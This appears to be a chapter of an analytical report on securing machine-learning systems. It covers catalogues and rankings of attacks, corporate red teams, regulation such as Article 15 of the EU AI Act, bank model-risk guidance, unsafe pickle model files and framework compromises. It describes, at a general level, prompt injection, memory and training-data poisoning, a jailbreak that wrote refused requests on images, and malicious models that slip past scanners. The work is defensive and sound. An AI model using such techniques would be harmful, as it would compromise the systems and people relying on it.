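ATLAS can rate an attack "Realized" after a single incident, and its poisoning cases include Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The rating therefore shows that poisoning happens, but a company can't use it to estimate how often. Nor does it contradict Raff and colleagues, who put the probability close to zero.

To use the catalogue, the bank's security team would go through the techniques one by one and cross out those that couldn't be used against the fraud model. For poisoning, it would write down where the payments used for training come from, who could add to them, which log would show the additions and who is responsible for checking that log. The divided teams of 2018 usually had no one responsible for checking.

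The catalogue can also help a team decide what to block first. MITRE (2026) examined attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. MITRE staff matched each attack to ATLAS techniques, charted the order of the techniques and looked for "chokepoints", techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these may stop several attacks.

However, naming an attack doesn't provide a defence against it. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures, but its page on poisoning has nothing linked to it yet. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS for working out what could go wrong with a system, on the grounds that teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook security risks or treat them as a "checkbox exercise". But Thoughtworks places ATLAS under "Assess", its category for tools worth exploring, which is a cautious rating for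 a catalogue that was by then more than five years old.

### OWASP's top tens

ATLAS doesn't rank attacks by importance. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of the worst risks in web software, has published a ranking of security risks for applications built on large language models since 2023. The current edition came out in August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order.

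| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (a model can do more than its task needs) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use and cost) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Leaked system prompts, now "hidden context exposure" | 7 | 8 |
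| Weaknesses in the databases a model searches | 8 | 9 |
| Careless handling of a model's output | 5 | 10 |

Poisoning ranked third in the first edition of OWASP's list, where its entry, *LLM03*, covered only training data. It has dropped one place in each edition since. A risk also falls when others rise past it, so the drop doesn't mean that poisoning has become rarer. Excessive agency rose three places as companies gave agents access to their systems.

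The 2026 edition is the first to use a large body of incident data. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which it could classify 6,639. It gave them about a quarter of the weight and practitioners' votes about three-quarters. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 for votes ($v$) and another for incidents ($i$):

$$\text{total} = 0.75\,v + 0.25\,i$$

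A risk with every vote and no incidents would score 75. A risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score of about 67 to match that. OWASP's actual method may differ in detail, but with weights like these, a risk can rank first with hardly any incidents.

Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten LLM risks, but would not have made the list on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP explains that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". EchoLeak is consistent with this, since Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it. But the same argument could justify a top ranking for any risk that gets a lot of attention, and nobody can test it without a count of the attacks that defenders stopped. The ranking is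 better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of where harm occurs.

In December 2025 OWASP added a list of security risks for AI agents. More than 100 people contributed, and according to OWASP (2025) the reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP links the list's entries to incidents, such as hidden prompts that made office assistants leak data.

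The agent list includes "Memory & Context Poisoning", which means planting false information in what an agent stores or reads. This attack doesn't require training data. A supplier that tells the bank it has dealt with poisoning may therefore mean the refund agent's memory, the underlying model's training data, or both.

It is hard to say how many organisations act on these lists. OWASP (2026) reports 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours and a community of more than 30,000 people, which is the membership of a LinkedIn group. Several of the project's sponsors sell AI security products, so they have a reason to want the risks widely known, but a team can use the list without buying anything.

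### Red teams at Microsoft, Facebook and Google

A few large companies hired people to attack their own models years before anyone required it. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary flaws and to try evasion attacks on predictive models.

Facebook's team grew out of a three-day contest that year, in which employees competed to fool the company's AI systems. WIRED's *Facebook's 'Red Team' Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020) describes two of the entries. One group confused the hate speech filters by mixing languages within a post. Another found a weakness that Facebook did not consider urgent and left open, and in early 2019 people used it to spread pornography on Instagram. Cristian Canton, who organised the contest, made such testing his full-time job.

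When Google began AI red teaming depends on what counts as a red team. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) lists Google among companies that had introduced such teams since 2019, but the Google group it describes tested for fairness, such as whether an image model worked equally well across skin tones. Forbes' *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers* (2023) dates Google's separate AI red team to 2023. That July, Fabian and Crisp's *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (2023) listed data poisoning among six types of attack for such teams to simulate.

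Microsoft has published the most about its red-teaming results. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

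The team found that simple methods often worked as well as calculated ones, and sometimes better, which agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing study. One image model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the same request across a picture. A video-processing product had an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems through a specially made file. The weakness was unrelated to the model, and the engineers fixed it in the usual way, by updating the component and isolating it from the network.

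Bullwinkel and colleagues are stricter about language models, concluding that a company should assume a model that reads untrusted text can produce any output, including whatever private information it was given. For the bank, this is another reason to cap what its refund agent can pay out.

None of the paper's five case studies involves poisoning, and three deal with scams, users in distress and gender bias. The team has spent a growing share of its effort on harmful content, so a company can truthfully say it has an AI red team even if nobody there has ever tested the effects of tampering with training data. The team only finds problems, and the product teams have to fix them. Bryan (2024), in slides from the Microsoft team, reports hundreds of findings in a year but not how many led to fixes.

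Bryan's slides also show that the team doubled in size within a year, and staffing figures are rare in this field. According to the slides, the team tested about 100 systems in that year alone, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues count about 100 products since 2021. Either most of the testing took place in that year or the two sources count differently.

Few organisations could copy this. In 2022, testing a single project at Microsoft or Google took between six weeks and three months, and both companies declined to tell Tech Brew what share of their projects they tested this way. Microsoft has since released its testing software, PyRIT, for anyone to use. PyRIT helps test generative models, but the bank would still need its own test for the fraud model, such as adding a few thousand invented purchases to a copy of the training data and retraining the model on it.

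### From advice to a standard

NIST published its voluntary risk management framework for AI in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists security among the qualities of a trustworthy system, with fairness and privacy. An organisation that follows it has to evaluate the security of its AI and document the result, but can choose how. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which is also voluntary, supplies the technical detail.

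In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development with its American counterpart and agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation, much as the security development lifecycle does for ordinary software.

The UK government's code of practice of January 2025 is more specific. Its 13 principles range from training staff to disposing of old models safely. It acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, and says they should therefore record where and when they got such data, including the address of the web page. If somebody later reports that a page was poisoned, developers can check whether their model was trained on it.

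The British code is also voluntary. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223, which makes it easier to use in a contract. For example, a bank that wants protection against poisoning can ask a supplier to meet the standard instead of writing its own requirements.

OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends that companies add training data, test data and model parameters to their existing security management systems, so that the usual encryption, staff screening and access rules apply to them. If a company has yearly security audits, they would then cover the data used to train its fraud model.

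Some of the advice is poor. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists ten measures, most of them sensible, such as tracking where data came from, checking suppliers and keeping old versions of datasets. But one measure describes federated learning as a way to test a model's robustness. Federated learning means training a shared model on data that stays with several owners, any of whom could poison it. Another measure is meant to reduce false statements by chatbots, which is a different problem. A company that worked through the list to satisfy a customer could spend money on both measures without becoming any safer from poisoning.

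For agents, experts have more recently agreed on principles that an auditor could examine. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten in the second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, including giving an agent only the access it needs, making its actions traceable to an identity, and being able to interrupt it. They add that the evidence and tools are much better developed for some principles than for others, and that systems of several agents are among the weakest areas.

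*Data poisoning*, a draft requirement for certifying AI systems, cites two catalogues of attacks, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, along with the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure. A certifier who asks a company about poisoning under this requirement would be using material that began with researchers and security analysts.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

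The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the clearest legal duty. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and alter their use, outputs or performance.

The article then lists attacks that would once have appeared only in research papers. Where appropriate, a system's provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned borrowed components such as pretrained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. A provider that breaks the Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

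High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loan applications. The bank's model for approving personal loans is therefore covered, but its fraud model is not, because the Act excludes financial fraud detection from the credit-scoring category. Article 15 requires only the loan model to be protected against poisoning, even if both models run on the same servers and are trained on the same customers' data.

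The duty falls on the provider, which is the bank if it trained the loan model itself and normally the vendor if the bank bought it. A bank that bought the model mainly has to follow the vendor's instructions and monitor how the system performs. This division makes sense for poisoning, because usually only the vendor can check for it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules (Euronews, 2025). The amending law was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

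| System | New start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as the loan model | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the December 2027 date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. The delay does not change the article's substance. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as new deadlines, clearer powers for supervisors and added legal clarity.

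Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the EU wanted the technical standards to be ready before enforcement began. There is a case for this, because without a written standard a bank can't easily prove that its defences against poisoning are "appropriate", and an auditor can't easily prove that they aren't. But the extra 16 months also reward companies that had done nothing, and some that had planned to start in 2026 will presumably now wait, as some companies in McKinsey's 2021 survey were already doing.

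### Buyers, insurers and investors

A large customer can impose a requirement sooner than a parliament can. Many organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey already check AI tools before using them, which gives suppliers a reason to prepare answers. A supplier that sells to 50 banks may find it cheaper to meet one demanding standard than to fill in 50 questionnaires.

Finance has gone further than most industries in agreeing on the questions, perhaps because supervisors had rules for banks' models before 2015. Five banks contributed to ATLAS, and the open-source finance group FINOS has included the risks to agents in its AI governance framework, as FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows. Public buyers in Europe can use model contract clauses that the European Commission helped to develop. One clause covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a city buying a high-risk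 system in 2026 could write into its contract the requirements that Article 15 will make legally binding in December 2027.

There is less evidence that insurers have pushed companies to protect their models. Insurers can charge less to customers with good defences, as some do for ordinary cybersecurity, or they can refuse to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion may make a company more careful because it must pay for any loss itself, but the insurer then has no reason to inspect its defences. A separate cyber policy may still cover an attack.

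Investors learn about companies' security mainly through disclosures required by stock market rules. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules requiring listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, and to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The rules don't single out attacks on models. If an attacker poisoned a large bank's fraud detection model, the bank would have to lose a great deal of money before the incident became material, and it would first have to notice that poisoning had caused the losses. These disclosures are therefore unlikely to reveal any but the largest attacks.

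### Real defences or paperwork

Supporters of rules can point to Bengio and colleagues, who write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that regulation can also make attacks more expensive, by raising the standard of defence across an industry and by punishing attackers.

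Research on individual programmers also supports this view. In a study by Naiakshina and others, students did more about security when somebody asked them to. The engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed seldom had a client or course that required security work. A legal duty would at least give such engineers a reason to offer managers who say there is no time for it.

Critics expect companies to produce documents instead, much as one respondent in Boenisch and colleagues' study dealt with EU data protection law by ticking boxes. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". It examines six publicly reported exercises, mostly by companies testing their own models, and notes that industry teams don't disclose all their methods. An outsider who reads that a model passed such a test can't tell how hard the testers tried.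 The AI Act has a similar weakness, because the provider of a loan model assesses its own compliance without an outside inspector.

The gang's attack on the bank is a useful test of this dispute because it poisons the training data without breaking any rule about how the bank stores that data.

| Recommended measure | What it would do about the gang |
|---|---|
| Record where the data came from | Nothing at first, because the purchases really did come from the bank's customers |
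| Keep versions of the dataset | Nothing at first, because nobody altered a stored record |
| Check data suppliers | Nothing, because no supplier was involved |
| Look for unusual data before training | It might reveal a group of new accounts that all shop at night |
| Attack a copy of the model | It could show how many such purchases would change the model's decisions |

The bank could carry out the first three measures, pass an audit and still approve the £600 payment at two in the morning. An auditor who looked at the data itself might not do much better. If one training record in 1,000 came from the gang and the auditor examined 100 at random, the chance of seeing even one would be

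$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or less than 10%, and the auditor would then have to realise that an ordinary-looking purchase was suspicious.

The records are still worth keeping because they help a bank repair its model after an attack. Once the police identify the gang's accounts, a bank with good records can find and remove every payment those accounts made, then retrain the model. It can also go back to the version of the data from before the accounts existed. Without records, it might have to throw away months of good data or keep using a model it no longer trusts.

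It is unclear how much difference the rules have made. The UK government's annual survey first covered AI security in August 2025, seven months after the code of practice came out, so it provides no baseline for measuring the code's effect. The World Economic Forum's figure for checks on AI tools rose before Article 15 applied to anyone. The code recommends publishing a way for outsiders to report flaws, but more than a third of the AI vendors studied in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* had none. Many of those vendors were probably outside the UK, and the code is voluntary even within the UK.

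The EU's exemption for fraud detection could provide better evidence of whether the law improves security after December 2027, when many European banks will run loan models that fall under Article 15 alongside fraud models that don't. If researchers measured the defences on each before and after the deadline, a larger improvement in the loan models would suggest that the law had an effect. They would also have to attack both kinds of model to find out whether security had improved in practice. The comparison would be imperfect, because loan and fraud teams differ in other ways and banks may protect both kinds of model alike.

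## What early adoption left behind

In December 2027, some of the fraud and loan models that European banks run will be old or will depend on code and file formats from years when few people thought about attacks on models. A bank required by law to protect such a model will still have to find it, understand how it works and change it without breaking anything that relies on it.

### Debt in the code

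Programmers call the extra work that a shortcut causes later "technical debt", a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team that skips tests or documentation finishes sooner, but each later change to the code takes more work. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to ML. Sculley and nine other Google engineers had found that launching an ML system was fairly quick and cheap, while maintaining it for years was difficult and expensive.

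"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" does not discuss attackers, but much of what it describes also makes a model harder to defend. One example is the "undeclared consumer", a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose a bank writes its fraud scores to a log, and the marketing department starts using the log to decide who gets a credit card offer. If data scientists later retrain the model to resist altered payments, the scores shift and so do the offers. After one such surprise, managers may prefer to leave the model alone. The log also shows marketing staff, and perhaps an outside agency, scores that the bank believed were secret, which makes the model easier to copy.

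Thresholds that someone sets by hand are another weak point. The bank blocks payments that score above 4. Suppose a retraining run produces weights of (0.25, 1, 0.5), exactly half the old ones. The model still ranks all payments in the same order, but the thief's £600 purchase at two in the morning now scores

$$0.25 \times 6 + 1 + 0.5 = 3$$

and goes through, although nobody has attacked the model. Lowering the threshold to 2 solves the problem completely, if someone remembers to do it. That gets harder when an organisation runs dozens or hundreds of models at once, as Sculley and colleagues say mature ones may.

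"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" estimates that a mature system may be at most 5% ML code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of a ready-made package. Because this code is written for one package, trying another can become too expensive. Old experimental code left in a system is also dangerous. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

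The paper describes experience at one very large company and contains no measurements. Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no strict metric, and they write that there can be good reasons to take it on. A bank that had waited until 2020 to build a fraud model with little technical debt would have lost money to fraudsters in the meantime.

Some of their remedies for accidents would also work against attackers. They suggest limiting what a system may do automatically and regularly comparing a model's predictions with what happens. If the bank's model expects 1% of night-time payments at new shops to be fraudulent and investigators later find 3%, something is wrong, whether the cause is a gang or a bug. An overall average could hide this, so the bank would have to compare the figures for each kind of payment.

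### Files that run code when someone loads them

A developer has to save a trained model to a file before anyone else can use it. Python, the main language for ML, comes with a tool for this called pickle, which can save almost any object in a program's memory. A data scientist could use it to save a model with its settings and custom parts in a single step, and popular libraries such as PyTorch adopted it.

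Pickle is convenient because its files contain instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when someone loads the file. One instruction can import a function by name, and another can call it. A legitimate library might use these instructions to call a function that reads the weights into memory, but an attacker can use them to call one that passes commands to the operating system. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates this with a model file that contains a command to delete everything on the disk.

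Loading the file is enough to run the attacker's code, even if the victim never uses the model. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would copy passwords and then let the model load normally. If a data scientist at the bank downloads a pretrained model and loads it on a computer that can read customers' payments, the attacker's code may be able to read those payments too.

Programmers had publicised this danger since 2011 (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025), several years before PyTorch appeared. *PickleBall* studied Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these still contained a pickle file. The models available only as pickles included more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

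Kellas and colleagues put downloads from repositories with pickle files at 2.1 billion a month, but that overstates the exposure. About 1.7 billion came from repositories that also offered a safer format, and the count doesn't show which file people downloaded. The roughly 400 million downloads from pickle-only repositories are a better minimum estimate. The paper is less clear about how many repositories were pickle-only. It gives their share as 21%, but its count of 4,553 would be 27% of the 16,661 repositories in the final month.

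Unsafe formats are also much more common than malicious files. Researchers have found pickled models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the computer. In one study that Kellas and colleagues cite, the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year, but it could still be low if it started very low. In their own tests, Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious models, some of which were synthetic, while Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million models.

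### Safer formats and safer loading

In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. In this format, the bank's toy model would be a file containing 0.5, 2 and 1, with nothing to execute. *Models Are Codes* (2024), which compares 15 formats, classes safetensors as secure for this reason.

Experts disagree more about the formats in between. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* lists ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, among those vulnerable to code injection. Kellas and colleagues write that attackers could abuse ONNX in specific settings but that nobody has observed a real attack.

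Safetensors can't replace pickle everywhere. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) gives two reasons. A model may include custom parts that safetensors can't store, and older programs may accept only pickle files. People who convert a model often keep the pickle file alongside the new one so that those programs can still load it.

A safe format also doesn't prevent poisoning. If a gang had shifted the bank's weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0), a safetensors file could still store them and would load without any warning. A company that has converted all its files has dealt with malicious code, but it is no better able to tell whether it can trust the models.

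The other approach is to keep pickle and restrict what it can do. In 2022 PyTorch introduced a loading mode that allows only a short list of functions, and about two years later made it the default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that would not load in this mode. The other 85% or so could have used it without changes, so the new default probably protected many people who had never heard of the problem.

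However, the refusals are a nuisance, so some library developers have switched the protection off. One library where this happened is flair, which analyses text and has a model with over a million downloads. People who load that model have to rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which marks the file as suspicious although it is harmless. After a few false alarms, many users will presumably stop reading the warnings. Scanners also miss malicious models, because they look for a fixed list of dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues built two that got past two leading scanners.

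Their own tool, PickleBall, analyses a library's source code to determine which functions the library's harmless models need, and blocks everything else. It stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, which is better than the alternatives they tested. But about 50 harmless models still failed to load, and an engineer who needs one of them has the same reason to switch the protection off as flair's developers did.

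### PyTorch's test version and Ray's open servers

Attackers can also get in through the frameworks. PyTorch publishes a nightly test version, which in 2022 needed a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public index where Python's installer also looks, and the installer installed the public copy instead. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the test version on Linux with the usual command got the malicious package. It collected files, including the keys programmers use to log in to other computers, and sent them to the attacker.

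PyTorch's developers renamed the package and reserved the old name so that nobody could use it again. The ordinary version of PyTorch was not affected, which limited the damage. A security researcher had already demonstrated the same trick against Apple, Microsoft and other companies in early 2021.

Ray, an open-source framework from the University of California, Berkeley, spreads computing work over many machines. Its developers designed it for trusted networks, where everyone who can reach the system is allowed to use it. It therefore accepted jobs without a password, and since a job can be any program, anyone who could reach a Ray server could run code on it. Some organisations then ran Ray on cloud machines that were open to the internet.

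In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers for about seven months to mine cryptocurrency and collect passwords and keys. In November 2025 it described a second campaign that used the same opening. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because its documentation told users to keep Ray inside a controlled network. Some security scanners ignored the problem, despite its public reference number, because its status was "disputed", so a security team that relied on one of them might never have heard of it.

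Anyscale had a point, because Ray is meant to run other people's programs, and no software is safe if users ignore the instructions. But data scientists often set up such systems themselves, without help from anyone who knew what a controlled network was, so a product that is safe only when experts install it will be unsafe in many places once non-experts adopt it.

These were ordinary attacks. Nobody altered a payment to fool a model or poisoned training data. A security team that knew PyTorch's test version and Ray were running could have dealt with both cases using familiar methods, such as pinning package versions and closing network ports.

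### Missing records

A company can lose track of a model it still uses. For example, a data scientist might build a model as an experiment and leave after another team has started using it. The model keeps running, but its only documentation is an old presentation.

Documentation is easiest to check for public models. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues, which found that fewer than half of the models studied had a model card, a standard description of what a model is for and how well it works. Most cards had a completed training section, but fewer than 20% covered risks and limitations. Documentation inside companies may be worse, because outsiders don't depend on it, or better, because a manager or regulator can require it.

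Even a complete model card contains little about security. The template, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, has nine sections, including intended use, training data, ethical considerations and separate results for different groups of people. It reflects what outsiders mostly asked organisations about at the time, which was accuracy, privacy and fairness. Companies that built their AI reviews around those subjects ended up with an approval process that didn't require anyone to ask who might attack the model.

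Cara Ellen Appel's *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes a tenth section for security. The bank could fill it in for its fraud model like this.

| Proposed entry | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | A thief earns money from every fraudulent payment that we approve |
| Training data | Any customer can add records by making payments |
| Model security | We have not trained the model on altered examples |
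| Stealing and inference | Cardholders see "approved" or "refused" and can try again, with no limit on attempts |
| Security testing | None since launch |

Writing such a section takes less than an hour. Its last two lines would tell a security manager where to start, but they would be just as useful to a thief. Appel acknowledges that the section could help attackers, especially with public models. A bank can keep the full version internal, but the developer of an open model must either publish it or leave users without the information.

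Appel's more serious worry is that the person filling in the card may not know the answers, and that people who leave existing sections blank will probably leave a new one blank too. Appel suggests an experiment in which an organisation makes the new section compulsory for only some teams, and testers then attack both groups' models. That would show whether answering the questions leads developers to build safer models.

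### The bank routine of 2011

Large American banks had better records than most organisations because their supervisors expected them to keep records. The supervisors had written about credit scoring as early as 1997. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued general instructions in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

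Under this guidance, a bank should keep a list of all its models, including those in development or recently retired, with the names of the people responsible. Every model should have an owner who answers for its use. The documentation should let someone who has never seen the model understand how it works and where it fails. People who did not build the model should test it before its first use and have the authority to stop the bank from using it. The bank should review each model at least once a year and apply the same principles to models it buys.

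This would have answered many of the questions that data scientists elsewhere could not, such as who was responsible for a model. But the guidance never mentions attackers. The Federal Reserve's cover letter describes the danger as losses from decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". When the fraud model approves the thief's £200 payment at noon, its weights fit the data and the bank is using it as intended, so it is neither incorrect nor misused.

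Some of the required tests come close to a security test. The Federal Reserve and OCC tell banks to make small changes to a model's inputs and see how much the output moves, since a big jump suggests that the model is unstable. An attacker looks for such jumps too. But the toy fraud model would pass this test, because its score falls by exactly 0.5 for each £100 taken off the payment, and the thief can still lower the score by choosing a smaller amount. The guidance comes closest to addressing security where it says that only approved people should be able to change a model's code and that the bank should log every change. This would make it harder for a dishonest employee to tamper with the model, but the thief doesn't need to change any code.

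A written rule also doesn't show what banks did. Around nine years after the guidance came out, one bank told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it wanted to protect the client and employee information in its ML models but had no plan for doing so. This shows that the routine was not sufficient, but the study included only two banks, so it can't show how often the routine failed.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

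| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| List of models | Banks should keep one, including recently retired models | "Common industry practice", for models in use or development |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model's risk and purpose require |
| Generative AI and agents | Not yet an issue | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
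| Attackers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The 2026 text sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. A reasonable argument for this is that specialists could spend the time a yearly review of every minor model takes on the important models instead. But the yearly reviews also gave banks a chance to look at forgotten models, and banks now have less reason to do them. The text also omits the sentence about who may change a model's code.

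### Older models and the attention on chatbots

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the change, said the supervisors planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative AI and agents. On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI, announced a framework for its bank examiners with 16 components, including cybersecurity. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) explains that the framework applies more to generative AI and agents, while the April guidance covers other models.

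An examiner looking at the example bank's refund agent would therefore have a framework with a part on cybersecurity, while the main document for the fraud model never mentions attackers. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because general rules on bank security apply to both systems, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks. But the difference still affects which questions an examiner is likely to ask.

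Attention has also shifted to generative models and agents elsewhere. OWASP's best-known AI lists cover language models and agents, Microsoft's free testing software is for generative models, and NIST's latest draft concentrates on agents. This makes sense, since those systems are new and can do a lot of damage. A security team with a free week will probably spend it on the agent that can pay refunds rather than on a fraud model that has run for eight years without a known attack.

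It is harder to say whether older models are less well protected as a result. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations further along with AI reported more defences. This doesn't rule out neglect of older models, because the survey counted the kinds of defence an organisation had, not the models it defended. For example, a bank with 40 old models and 10 new ones might use five kinds of defence, but only on the new ones. It would report more defences than a newcomer with two, even though 80% of its models had none. Experience may help an organisation protect new models without leading it to add defences to older ones.

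Old models also have some advantages. Fraud teams have watched their systems for years and know what normal losses look like, so they may notice an attack that would go unnoticed in a new chatbot. A simple model with three inputs is easier to understand than a language model. Many old models have no outside users, so an attacker cannot query them.

The OCC's framework offers a good principle for deciding between old and new systems, which is to base the level of control on what could happen if a system fails rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By that standard, a plain fraud model that decides on a million payments a day deserves more protection than a chatbot that helps with meeting notes.

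A large bank could find out whether it neglects its older models without a new survey. If it still keeps the list of models that the 2011 guidance called for, it already has the dates of past and planned reviews. It would need to add the year each model went into use and the date it was last tested against attacks, then compare old and new models of similar importance.

### The comparison with Code Red

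People who want organisations to take ML security more seriously sometimes point to Microsoft, which changed how it wrote software after the Code Red worm of July 2001. The worm sent Microsoft's web server software more data than it had room for, which let the worm overwrite part of the computer's memory with its own instructions. It infected hundreds of thousands of servers, although Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier.

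During the two-month halt that led to the security development lifecycle, security experts worked side by side with Microsoft's programmers. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that known vulnerabilities fell by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of the company's database software. Their paper was written by Microsoft employees, and the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. But a fall that large is hard to explain by chance or a lack of interest in looking.

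The comparison works well for some of what early ML adoption left behind and badly for the rest.

| | Code Red | Unsafe model files and open Ray servers | The £200 payment at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | An error in code that ran by default | Software that trusted any file or any job | No error; the model worked as designed |
| Who could fix it | Microsoft | Framework developers and their users | Each bank, for its own model |
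| What the fix cost users | Installing an update | Some old models no longer load; more work to set up networks | More refusals of honest customers |
| How victims noticed | Slow servers and defaced websites | Odd computing bills or misused keys, or not at all | A complaint from the cardholder |

Pickle files and Ray closely resemble the Microsoft case. A few developers chose convenient defaults, and many others copied them. Changing a default, as PyTorch did with its safer loading mode, can protect people who know nothing about the problem. Even in these cases, no single company can do what Microsoft did, because the framework, the library, the repository and the model often belong to different organisations, and any of them can undo another's protection, as flair's developers did.

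Two months of expert work would not repair the fraud model in the same way, but the experts could still improve other parts of the lifecycle, such as the payment limits, the records of where the data came from and the plan for responding to an attack.

Microsoft was under commercial pressure as well. In September 2001 the consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both Code Red and a second worm, Nimda, to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Those companies knew which product had failed and could buy a different one. By contrast, a cardholder whose money disappears can't tell whether a model approved the payment, let alone whether another bank's model would have refused it. The bank will usually refund the money and record the case as fraud, and the people who built the model may never hear about it.
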